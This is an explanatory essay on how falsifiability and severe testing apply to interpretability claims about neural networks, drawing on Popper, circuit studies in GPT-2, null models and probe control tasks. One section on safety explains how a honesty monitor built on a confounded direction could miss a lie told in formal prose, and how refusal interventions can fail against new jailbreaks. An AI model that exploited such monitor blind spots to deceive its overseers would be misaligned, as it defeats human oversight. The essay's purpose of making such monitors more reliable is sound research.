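# Falsifiability of theories about neural network internals: how to design experiments that could refute them

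## What do researchers claim when they explain a network's internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. It is needed because nobody writes down the procedure that a finished network follows. Developers design a training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers that make the network work. Researchers then examine the trained network and propose what its procedure is, for example by claiming that a certain part detects curves or copies names. The term's meaning has shifted since Chris Olah coined it around 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses, ranging from the narrow one given here, which requires a claim about causes, to a loose one that covers all research on interpreting AI.

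Whether an experiment could refute an explanation of a network's internals depends on exactly what the explanation claims, and the same few words can express a weak claim or a much stronger one.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The *weights* are numbers set by training that stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers that the parts of the network produce for a particular input. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer and has one activation.

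Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It keeps a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

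Some layers consist of *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. If $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, the head's output at token $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that goes from token $i$ to token $j$. As Elhage and colleagues stress, $A$ determines which tokens the information comes from, while the product $W_O W_V$ separately determines what the head moves and in what form it arrives. So "this head copies names" contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the head attends to names, and the second is that its weights turn a name's vector into something that raises the score of that same name.

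### Features, directions and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers claim a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's head. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Other neurons respond to a mix of things, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Partly for this reason, they tied features to *directions* rather than to single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or a line through the space whose axes are the neurons' activations. The general theory that networks encode features as directions is called the *linear representation hypothesis*.

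A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. In InceptionV1, for instance, a car detector uses features from the layer below it and responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In language models, the parts are often attention heads.

### Four tools

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Its accuracy on new examples measures how well that kind of classifier can recover the property, but does not show whether the network uses the property.

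*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measuring how much the output changes. A large change shows that the rest of the calculation depended on that part in some way, but not what the part contributed. The ablation may also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, which can itself cause odd behaviour.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patching activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a run on a prompt about the capital of France. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched part carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact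 that the answer is a city.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can measure how closely the sum matches the original activations and inspect the inputs on which each item is active. Neither check establishes whether the items are units of the original network's computation. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million items into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The items also depend on the data used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on chats had a good item for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text lacked.

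### A ladder of claims

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes roughly 80% of such sentences correctly (79.7% in the run reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit in the model does this in three steps: find the names, set aside the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. What they call name mover heads perform the last step by attending to earlier names and copying them. People can mean at least six things when they talk about such a head.

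| Claim | Applied to the head | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is present | Its activations differ when the name differs | Recorded activations |
| It can be read out | A probe recovers the name from its output | Probe accuracy on new sentences |
| It affects the output | Without the head, "Mary" gets a lower score | Ablation or patching |
| It does a stated job | It copies the name that it attends to | Its weights, and its behaviour on many kinds of text |
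| It is part of a stated algorithm | It copies the name that remains once other heads have ruled out the repeated one | Interventions on several parts, with effects predicted beforehand |
| All networks work this way | Language models in general complete such sentences with heads like this one | The same tests on many different models |

Showing that information is present in a network's activations establishes little. Changing a name in the prompt changes a great many later activations, though perhaps in a way too complex for a simple classifier to recover the name. Successful readout is more informative, but it still does not show that the head affects anything. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a layer's activations predict refusal accurately.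 An earlier layer could be encoding something else that drives both these activations and the refusal, in which case the layer under study does not cause the refusal. Only an intervention can distinguish this case from one in which it does.

An intervention can correctly measure a component's effect even when researchers are wrong about its function. Wang and colleagues also found heads that lower the right name's score, and guessed that these helped the model hedge against serious mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of these, head 10.7, across the full range of text GPT-2 small was trained on. They found that its main role is broader. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's score. In narrow tasks, this looks like a bias toward wrong answers. The measured effect was still correct,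 but the explanation of the head's function changed. The new explanation is also incomplete, covering 76.9% of the head's impact.

The claim about the name movers themselves held up better. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) introduces a method that works out from the weights which relations a head implements. The method classed all three name movers as copying names and found that each also implements many other relations. These results support the claim that the heads copy names, but not that copying names is their only function.

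Knowing each head's job still does not establish the algorithm. Under the three-step account, the heads also pass results to one another in a particular way, with one group, the S-inhibition heads, steering the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. The account also suggests that the circuit is the part of the network that produces the answer. But *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that when the researchers knocked out the name movers, "backup" heads that do not normally move the name took over, so a network can have more than one route to the same answer. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that patching can show that intervening on some set of parts is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that the set is necessary or the only one. A more demanding test is the interchange intervention, a patch whose effect researchers predict beforehand from the proposed algorithm.

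There is little evidence that name copying occurs in all networks. Other researchers found "mover" heads in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, and *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* classed those as name copiers too. This gives the general claim some support, but evidence from two models in one family is weak evidence about models with other designs and training data.

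Everyday wording makes it easy to claim more than an experiment shows. "The model encodes X" may report a probe's accuracy, or it may assert that the model computes with X. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often wording goes beyond the evidence in 50 papers. They had a language model grade each claim twice, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording could suggest. The wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported in 53.5% of 185 claims. This figure varies with the grading, falling to 47.0% if one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless, and to 41.9% in a second pass by the same model under a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the findings are unreliable, since many authors use "encodes" loosely and mean no more than "is decodable".

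Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined papers' reasoning instead of their verbs. In eight of ten papers, they found that a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, wholly or partly replaced the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one coder graded them, so the result shows that this practice exists in prominent work but not how common it is.

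### What makes a theory speculative

A theory about network internals is speculative when it covers cases nobody has measured or uses terms nobody has yet tied to a measurement. The field's founding claims were speculative in both ways. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which lasted and one of which proved badly wrong.

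The researchers' claim about similarity across models goes beyond the cases they studied. They had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers and called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that it could mislead, because a detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dogs' bodies in another might be highly correlated and still be different features.

The term "feature" is poorly defined. The glossary to *Zoom In* calls a feature meaningful if it "genuinely responds" to a property that can be put into words, but there is no procedure for deciding what counts as genuine. Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition. The linear representation hypothesis has also been loosely defined. An early version held that every feature is one-dimensional. Counterexamples refuted it, and the hypothesis's proponents clarified what they meant.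 The hypothesis can also mean that networks encode some concepts as directions, which has a good deal of support, or that they encode all concepts this way, which is false for some models. Until researchers say which version they mean, a counterexample may refute the hypothesis or merely prompt a new definition.

Narrow claims can be much easier to test. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. For three of these, they drew artificial curves and checked that each neuron fired only near its expected angle, rotated photographs and saw different neurons respond in turn, and set weights by hand according to their explanation, which produced detectors that behaved much like the originals. They conceded that some other, rare stimulus might still activate the neurons. The claim is about a few neurons in one network, and a reader knows what result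 would count against it.

### Why mistakes matter for safety

Researchers hope to use such explanations to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and to give assurance about how the systems will behave. An error in an explanation can then lead to a wrong decision about a system. Suppose a developer finds a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones and builds a monitor on it. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest examples also happened to be the formal ones, the data would fit "formality" just as well as "honesty". The monitor could then score perfectly in testing but miss a lie told in formal prose.

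Refusal raises a similar problem. An experiment may show that changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests on the prompts that the researchers tried, but the change may still fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards). Probes have similarly failed on data unlike their training data, and edits to a model's stored facts have failed when someone rephrased the question. Removing the part that seems to produce a harmful behaviour may not stop it either, because another part may take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for a harmless behaviour. Officials or executives who rely on the result may read only the abstract, and they could easily take "the refusal mechanism" to mean that researchers have shown there is no other.

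## What makes such a claim refutable?

A claim is refutable, or *falsifiable*, if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this as the mark of a scientific theory. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so it would have been wrong if stars near the sun had not appeared slightly out of place in photographs of an eclipse. Adler explained people's behaviour by their feelings of inferiority, and Popper could not think of any behaviour that would contradict this theory. It could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, by his need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and also a man who gives his life trying to save the child, by his need to prove that he dares to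 attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that this constant fit, which Adler's admirers saw as the theory's great strength, was a weakness.

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives a more exact definition. Take the set $B$ of all conceivable statements of particular fact, whether true or false. The *potential falsifiers* of a theory $T$ are the statements in $B$ that contradict it:

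$$F(T) = \{\, b \in B : T \text{ and } b \text{ cannot both be true} \,\}$$

A theory $T$ is falsifiable if $F(T)$, its set of potential falsifiers, is not empty. On this view, a theory's content is only that its potential falsifiers are false, so a theory that rules out more has more content.

A researcher might claim that a name mover head in GPT-2 small copies whichever name it attends to. One potential falsifier is the statement that the head attended to "Mary" in some sentence and lowered that name's score. The claim that the head "is involved in processing names" has hardly any potential falsifiers, because it is compatible with the head raising the name's score, lowering it or changing some other name's score.

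Popper distinguishes falsifiable theories from falsified ones. He would reject a theory only if a reproducible effect contradicted it, not because of a few stray observations. Measurements of neural networks are unusually easy to reproduce because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can read a network's numbers exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. An odd result on one sentence is therefore unlikely to be a measurement error, but it may still be peculiar to that sentence. To refute the claim about the name mover, researchers would want to find a class of sentences they can describe on which the head reliably lowers the name's score.

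### Claims that hardly anything could contradict

Some claims are easy to confirm and very hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove it, but no failed search could disprove it, because there is always somewhere else to look.

"There exists a neuron that responds to sarcasm" is a little better, because a network has a finite number of neurons and a researcher could check them all. But the size of the network makes a positive result cheap. Suppose that a network has 10,000 neurons, and that a neuron unconnected with sarcasm has a one in a thousand chance of passing the researcher's check. If the neurons pass or fail independently, about ten will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does is

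$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10000} \approx 0.99995$$

If the claim is about a direction instead of a neuron, we can't check every candidate, because there are infinitely many directions. Even a neuron that does detect sarcasm may have no effect on what the network does.

Vague words also protect a claim. Popper calls it a typical soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. Suppose someone claims that a network trained on records of chess games has a "world model". If a probe can read the location of the pieces from the activations, that seems to confirm the claim. If the probe fails, a defender can reply that the network represents the board in some other form. If the network makes illegal moves, the defender can reply that its world model is imperfect. The claim becomes refutable once its proponent states what it predicts, for example that changing the encoded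 location of a bishop will change which bishop moves the network rates as likely, including in board positions that never occur in real games.

### Blaming something else

Even a precise claim does not yield a prediction by itself. It needs *auxiliary assumptions*, which are the other things that must hold for the prediction to follow. If $T$ is the theory, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $P$ is the prediction, then

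$$(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

When $P$ turns out false, we can conclude only that at least one statement on the left is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Suppose researchers predict that GPT-2 small will stop favouring "Mary" once they ablate the name mover heads. The prediction assumes that no other part of the network takes over, that the ablation removes what the heads contribute without disturbing anything else, and that the test sentences call for copying a name. The first assumption is false, because backup heads take over. A researcher unaware of them could see a small effect and wrongly conclude that the name movers do not matter.

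Popper accepts that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always say that the results are unreliable or that the conflict will disappear as understanding grows. He therefore holds that whether a theory is falsifiable depends both on its wording and on whether its supporters agree not to rescue it in these ways. He asks them to settle beforehand which observations would refute it. With networks, researchers can often go further and test an auxiliary assumption separately, for example by checking whether other heads behave differently after the ablation.

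### Passing a test that a false claim would fail

A falsifiable claim may have passed only tests that it was almost bound to pass. The philosopher Deborah Mayo therefore holds that a result supports a claim only if the test was *severe*, meaning that the claim would probably have done worse if it were false. That is, $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim false})$ should be low.

In Popper's own example, the severe test of Einstein's theory was whether the stars' positions had shifted by the amount it implied. Testing only whether they had shifted could not have distinguished it from the older, classical theory. Popper admits in a footnote that the classical theory can account for about half of the shift if one assumes that light behaves like a stream of projectiles.

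*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem inside a network. A model translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and has to choose a gender. A neuron that pushes it towards the masculine form is active whenever the text mentions a doctor, which suggests that the model infers gender from profession. But suppose that in the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Then a neuron that detects men would behave identically. More sentences of the same kind would not test the claim about doctors, because it would pass on all of them even if it were false. Sentences about female doctors or male teachers could refute it.

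Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply severity to interpretability. They advise researchers to ask how likely their method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent when it is absent. Their main example is how language models recall facts. One hypothesis is that certain middle layers work like a lookup table, in which some vectors detect a subject such as "France" and partner vectors raise the scores of things associated with it. This hypothesis leads to a prediction about two sets of weights that anyone can inspect. Vilas and colleagues add that the prediction should differ from what would be expected in an untrained network, and that researchers should consider whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same result. They also suggest testing methods on systems whose workings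 are already known. If a method gives a positive result for a mechanism in a system built without it, its positive results on other systems are weak evidence.

### Rewriting a weak hypothesis

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied these ideas to neural network research at a time when much of it consisted of producing pictures. They argued that researchers relied too heavily on intuition and that the main obstacle was a lack of specific hypotheses with stated alternatives.

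They describe several other obstacles. Pictures can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. In an example they take from Huszár (2017), a neuron responds to images of random static, but a method that computes the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Researchers also trusted methods that nobody had properly checked, such as heat maps of the "important" parts of an image, some of which barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. Many results came without numbers, which made it easy to choose flattering examples. Many explanations were meant to help people, but few researchers ran experiments to check whether they did.

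To show what a better hypothesis looks like, Leavitt and Morcos rewrite one idea about feature-selective neurons three times. These neurons respond more strongly to some property of the input than to others. The version they call very weak is that such neurons "are the foundation of [deep neural network] function". They object that nobody could say what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation, so any dispute would be about the word "foundation".

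The weak version of the claim is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This adds a prediction, since they could find none. But it gives no baseline for how many such neurons would appear by chance, and a network could contain selective neurons that are not important to it.

The average version of the hypothesis adds a causal claim, that selectivity is *necessary* for the highest accuracy on test images. If so, ablating selective neurons should lower that accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result contradicts the hypothesis.

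The strong version of the claim predicts which images an ablation will affect and by how much. Ablating a neuron that is selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, such as images of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. This is a much more severe test than predicting only that accuracy will fall. Almost any damage to a network might lower its accuracy somewhat, but there is no obvious reason why general damage would lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to a neuron's selectivity for curves.

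The strong version also adds a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is correct, zeroing the activity along a curve direction should do more harm than ablating single curve neurons. Researchers learn something whichever hypothesis the result supports.

Even the strong version has weaknesses. If several neurons do the same job, ablating one may do little harm even though the job is essential. The comparison with directions may also be unfair, because there are far more directions than neurons, so a search among directions is more likely to find one that matters a great deal. Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons.

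### Training networks without selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos had tested that last question earlier the same year. Previous ablation studies disagreed about whether selectivity matters. For example, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found that it seemed not to matter when they removed neurons one at a time, but seemed helpful when they removed many together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that ablation shows only what happens when a network loses a neuron it had throughout training, not whether the network could have learned to do without such neurons.

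So they changed the training. They studied *class selectivity*, which is the degree to which a unit responds to one class of image, such as goldfish, more than to others. (A unit here is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image.) If $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that it responds to most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes, its selectivity is

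$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Training normally minimises a measure of error. Leavitt and Morcos had it minimise

$$\text{error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because its job is to name the class.

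One study of class selectivity in image classifiers set out what each result would mean. If class selectivity is necessary, penalising it should lower accuracy. If it is irrelevant, accuracy should stay the same, and if it is harmful, accuracy should rise. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier, with 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
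|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | About 3 times | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20 times | About 2% lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5 times | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 10 times | About 1% lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and a strong reward brought ResNet18 down to about 25%.

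The conclusion depends on the auxiliary assumption that the penalty removed selectivity. The penalty might instead have spread it across units, so that no single unit was selective but some weighted combination of them was. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the penalised networks with ordinary ones using a measure that ignores such rearrangement, and the two still differed. They also searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that even these became less selective as the penalty grew. The exception was the last two layers before the output, where the maximum stayed about the same, so class selectivity may have survived there, spread across units.

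This is strong evidence against the claim that these classifiers need the amount of class selectivity they normally learn. Ordinary networks may still use their selective units, since the penalised networks may solve the task differently. It also isn't evidence against the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because a curve is not a class and a curve detector may respond to many classes. Leavitt and Morcos tested only image classifiers, and note that a unit carrying some information about many classes would get a low selectivity score.

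### Falsifiability as an entry requirement

Ayonrinde and Jaburi later made falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. They say a valid explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be falsifiable. By this definition, an explanation that nothing could refute falls outside the field.

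A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes the condition as yielding testable predictions. Popper warns that being able to deduce statements from a theory is not enough. For example, "every occurrence has a cause" and "a catastrophe is occurring here" together imply that this catastrophe has a cause, but no observation could contradict that. "Some circuit in the model produces its refusals" has the same fault if "circuit" can mean any set of parts, because something inside the network always produces the output. The definition is useful only if "testable" means that the explanation rules out something that could have happened.

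Lee and colleagues propose using interpretability to evaluate AI models, so that developers can find faults that standard test scores miss. They argue that this requires claims to be falsifiable, reproducible (the same method finds the same mechanism again) and predictive (the claim can be used to predict what the model will do on new inputs). They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards.

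| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts have specified | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements about methods, but falsifiability is a property of claims. Researchers can use the same probe to support a modest claim that a property is readable or an extravagant one that the network understands it. Lee and colleagues also say that explanations based on sparse autoencoders often fail to be falsifiable, partly because changing the same item has different effects on similar inputs. But if someone claims that an item controls a behaviour, and changing the item often fails to change the behaviour, the claim has failed a test, so it is falsifiable and probably false. It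 would become unfalsifiable only if researchers kept it and treated every failure as an exception.

### Does a young field need hypotheses yet?

Many researchers would object that this is too much to ask of a young field, because someone has to look inside a network and describe what is there before anyone can form a good hypothesis about it. Vilas and colleagues trace this position to Chris Olah, who in 2023 described mechanistic interpretability as studying models "without a priori theories". Those who hold it worry that researchers who start with a theory will look for human concepts and find them, even when the network is doing something else. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it is hard to imagine anyone proposing that as a hypothesis before seeing it.

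The disagreement is about what exploration can establish. Popper would not object to exploring before forming a hypothesis. He thinks there is no logical method for having new ideas, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths that later became testable. Leavitt and Morcos likewise call intuition essential, and accept that researchers may use one method to suggest a hypothesis and another to test it.

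There are two reasons to think that exploration cannot establish much by itself. The first is that it also involves theories, though researchers may not state them, because someone has to choose which parts to examine and which inputs to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The second reason comes from neuroscience, where large projects to map the brain's connections were supposed to lead to explanations of thought. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who says these projects "overpromised and underdelivered".

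The other reason is that observations that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it. Popper described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. A researcher can make the same mistake by naming a neuron after what its most activating inputs have in common, then counting more such inputs as confirmation. To test the name, the researcher needs inputs that should not activate the neuron, or an intervention with a predicted effect.

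### Revisions that help and revisions that only protect

When a hypothesis fails, researchers usually revise it, often rightly. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished *progressive* revisions, which predict something new that turns out to be true, from *degenerating* ones, which only make the theory fit results already known. Popper similarly accepted a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the theory as a whole more testable.

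The backup-head explanation in GPT-2 small meets this standard because researchers looked for the replacement heads and found them. Without that search, "something else must have taken over" would have been a poor excuse. The copy suppression account of head 10.7 was also progressive, because it yielded predictions about all kinds of ordinary text, and McDougall and colleagues tested it on such text.

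The honesty monitor that misses lies in formal prose could lead to a degenerating revision. Its developer could say that the direction represents honesty except in formal writing. This fits the failure but predicts nothing else, and the next failure would call for another exception. If the developer instead proposed that the direction had represented informality, the revised claim would predict false alarms about honest formal letters, which is easy to check.

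Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to measure this difference. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they look for explanations that are *hard to vary*, meaning that no small change would improve them. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $x_T$ is the data that the explanation was fitted to and $k(E)$ measures its complexity. An exception for formal writing makes the explanation more complex, so it has to earn its place by making the data a good deal more probable. Since the formula uses only data already in hand, it can penalise a needless exception but cannot tell whether a revision predicts anything new. For that, they have a separate measure, which they call fruitfulness and connect with Lakatos. It is $P(x_I \mid E)$, the probability that the explanation gives to data $x_I$ that nobody had when they devised it.

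A theory's supporters can also save it by changing what its words mean. Popper allows new definitions but insists that the result is a new theory, which must be tested again from the beginning. Suppose "the network represents the board" first meant that a simple probe could read the position of each piece, and after a failure comes to mean that a more complex probe could. The earlier successes do not automatically support the new claim. Researchers need to check whether the more complex probe would also succeed on a network that had never learned the game.

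## Would the same evidence appear if the explanation were false?

One way to find out is to apply the whole method to a *null model*, a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism, and see whether the method still returns an explanation.

Bennett and colleagues created a famous null model in 2009 when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the increased chance of a coincidental match.

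*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration on a neural network. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. Then they calculated how strongly the averages' principal components (the directions along which they vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were statistically significant, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper lists similar results for many other methods, including causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

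The problems with the weak correlations and the probe need different remedies. The correlations may be only chance, whereas the probe may have found something real, because a random network still carries information about its input words.

### Six hundred chances to be lucky

Suppose that researchers calculate 600 correlations between sentiment and various parts of a network. They count a correlation as significant if $p < 0.05$, which means that a correlation at least this strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two things were unrelated. If nothing in the network is related to sentiment, they should still expect

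$$600 \times 0.05 = 30$$

significant correlations. They could publish the ten strongest with a plausible story about each, and all ten would be noise.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to $0.05/600 \approx 0.000083$. The chance of even one false hit among the 600 is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With 300 sentences, a correlation would have to reach about 0.23 to count, instead of about 0.11, so researchers will miss many real but weak relationships. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $0.05k/600$, and accepts the first $k$ results. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false hits among the accepted results to 5% or less.

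Either correction works only if researchers count every test they ran, including the layers and properties they tried and then dropped.

The salmon paper deliberately omitted the correction for multiple comparisons to show what an uncorrected analysis can find, and its weak correlations would probably not remain significant after correction. But the correction only guards against correlations that arise by chance. If words like "awful" have a detectable effect on a random network's activations, the correlation with sentiment is real, and collecting more reviews will make it more significant. To test whether training contributed to the correlation, researchers need a comparison network that also shows this effect.

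### Heat maps from random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this comparison for saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image are important to a network. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output. After 17 steps, no learned weights remained. At each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal.

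The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the class's score, passed the test, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

Other methods gave a mixed result. Integrated gradients, for example, in effect multiplies a gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of the network had become random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the old and new maps soon fell to about zero if they kept the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, but stayed well above zero if they ignored them. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have mistaken the random network's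 map for a real explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted most of a handwritten digit. In the researchers' example of medical scans, an explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

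They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that such maps misled people because edges stand out to human eyes, and a map that traces them highlights what a person would have pointed to anyway.

Researchers still use the random-weights test, but a pass is easy to overinterpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot when the weights were randomized, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which would also be true of a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle.

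### Control tasks for probes

Probes pose an additional problem because the probe itself learns. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe reading parts of speech from a language model's activations could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always be a preposition, for instance. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Knowing grammar does not help with this *control task*, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined

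$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

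All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way of limiting probes, did not reliably help.

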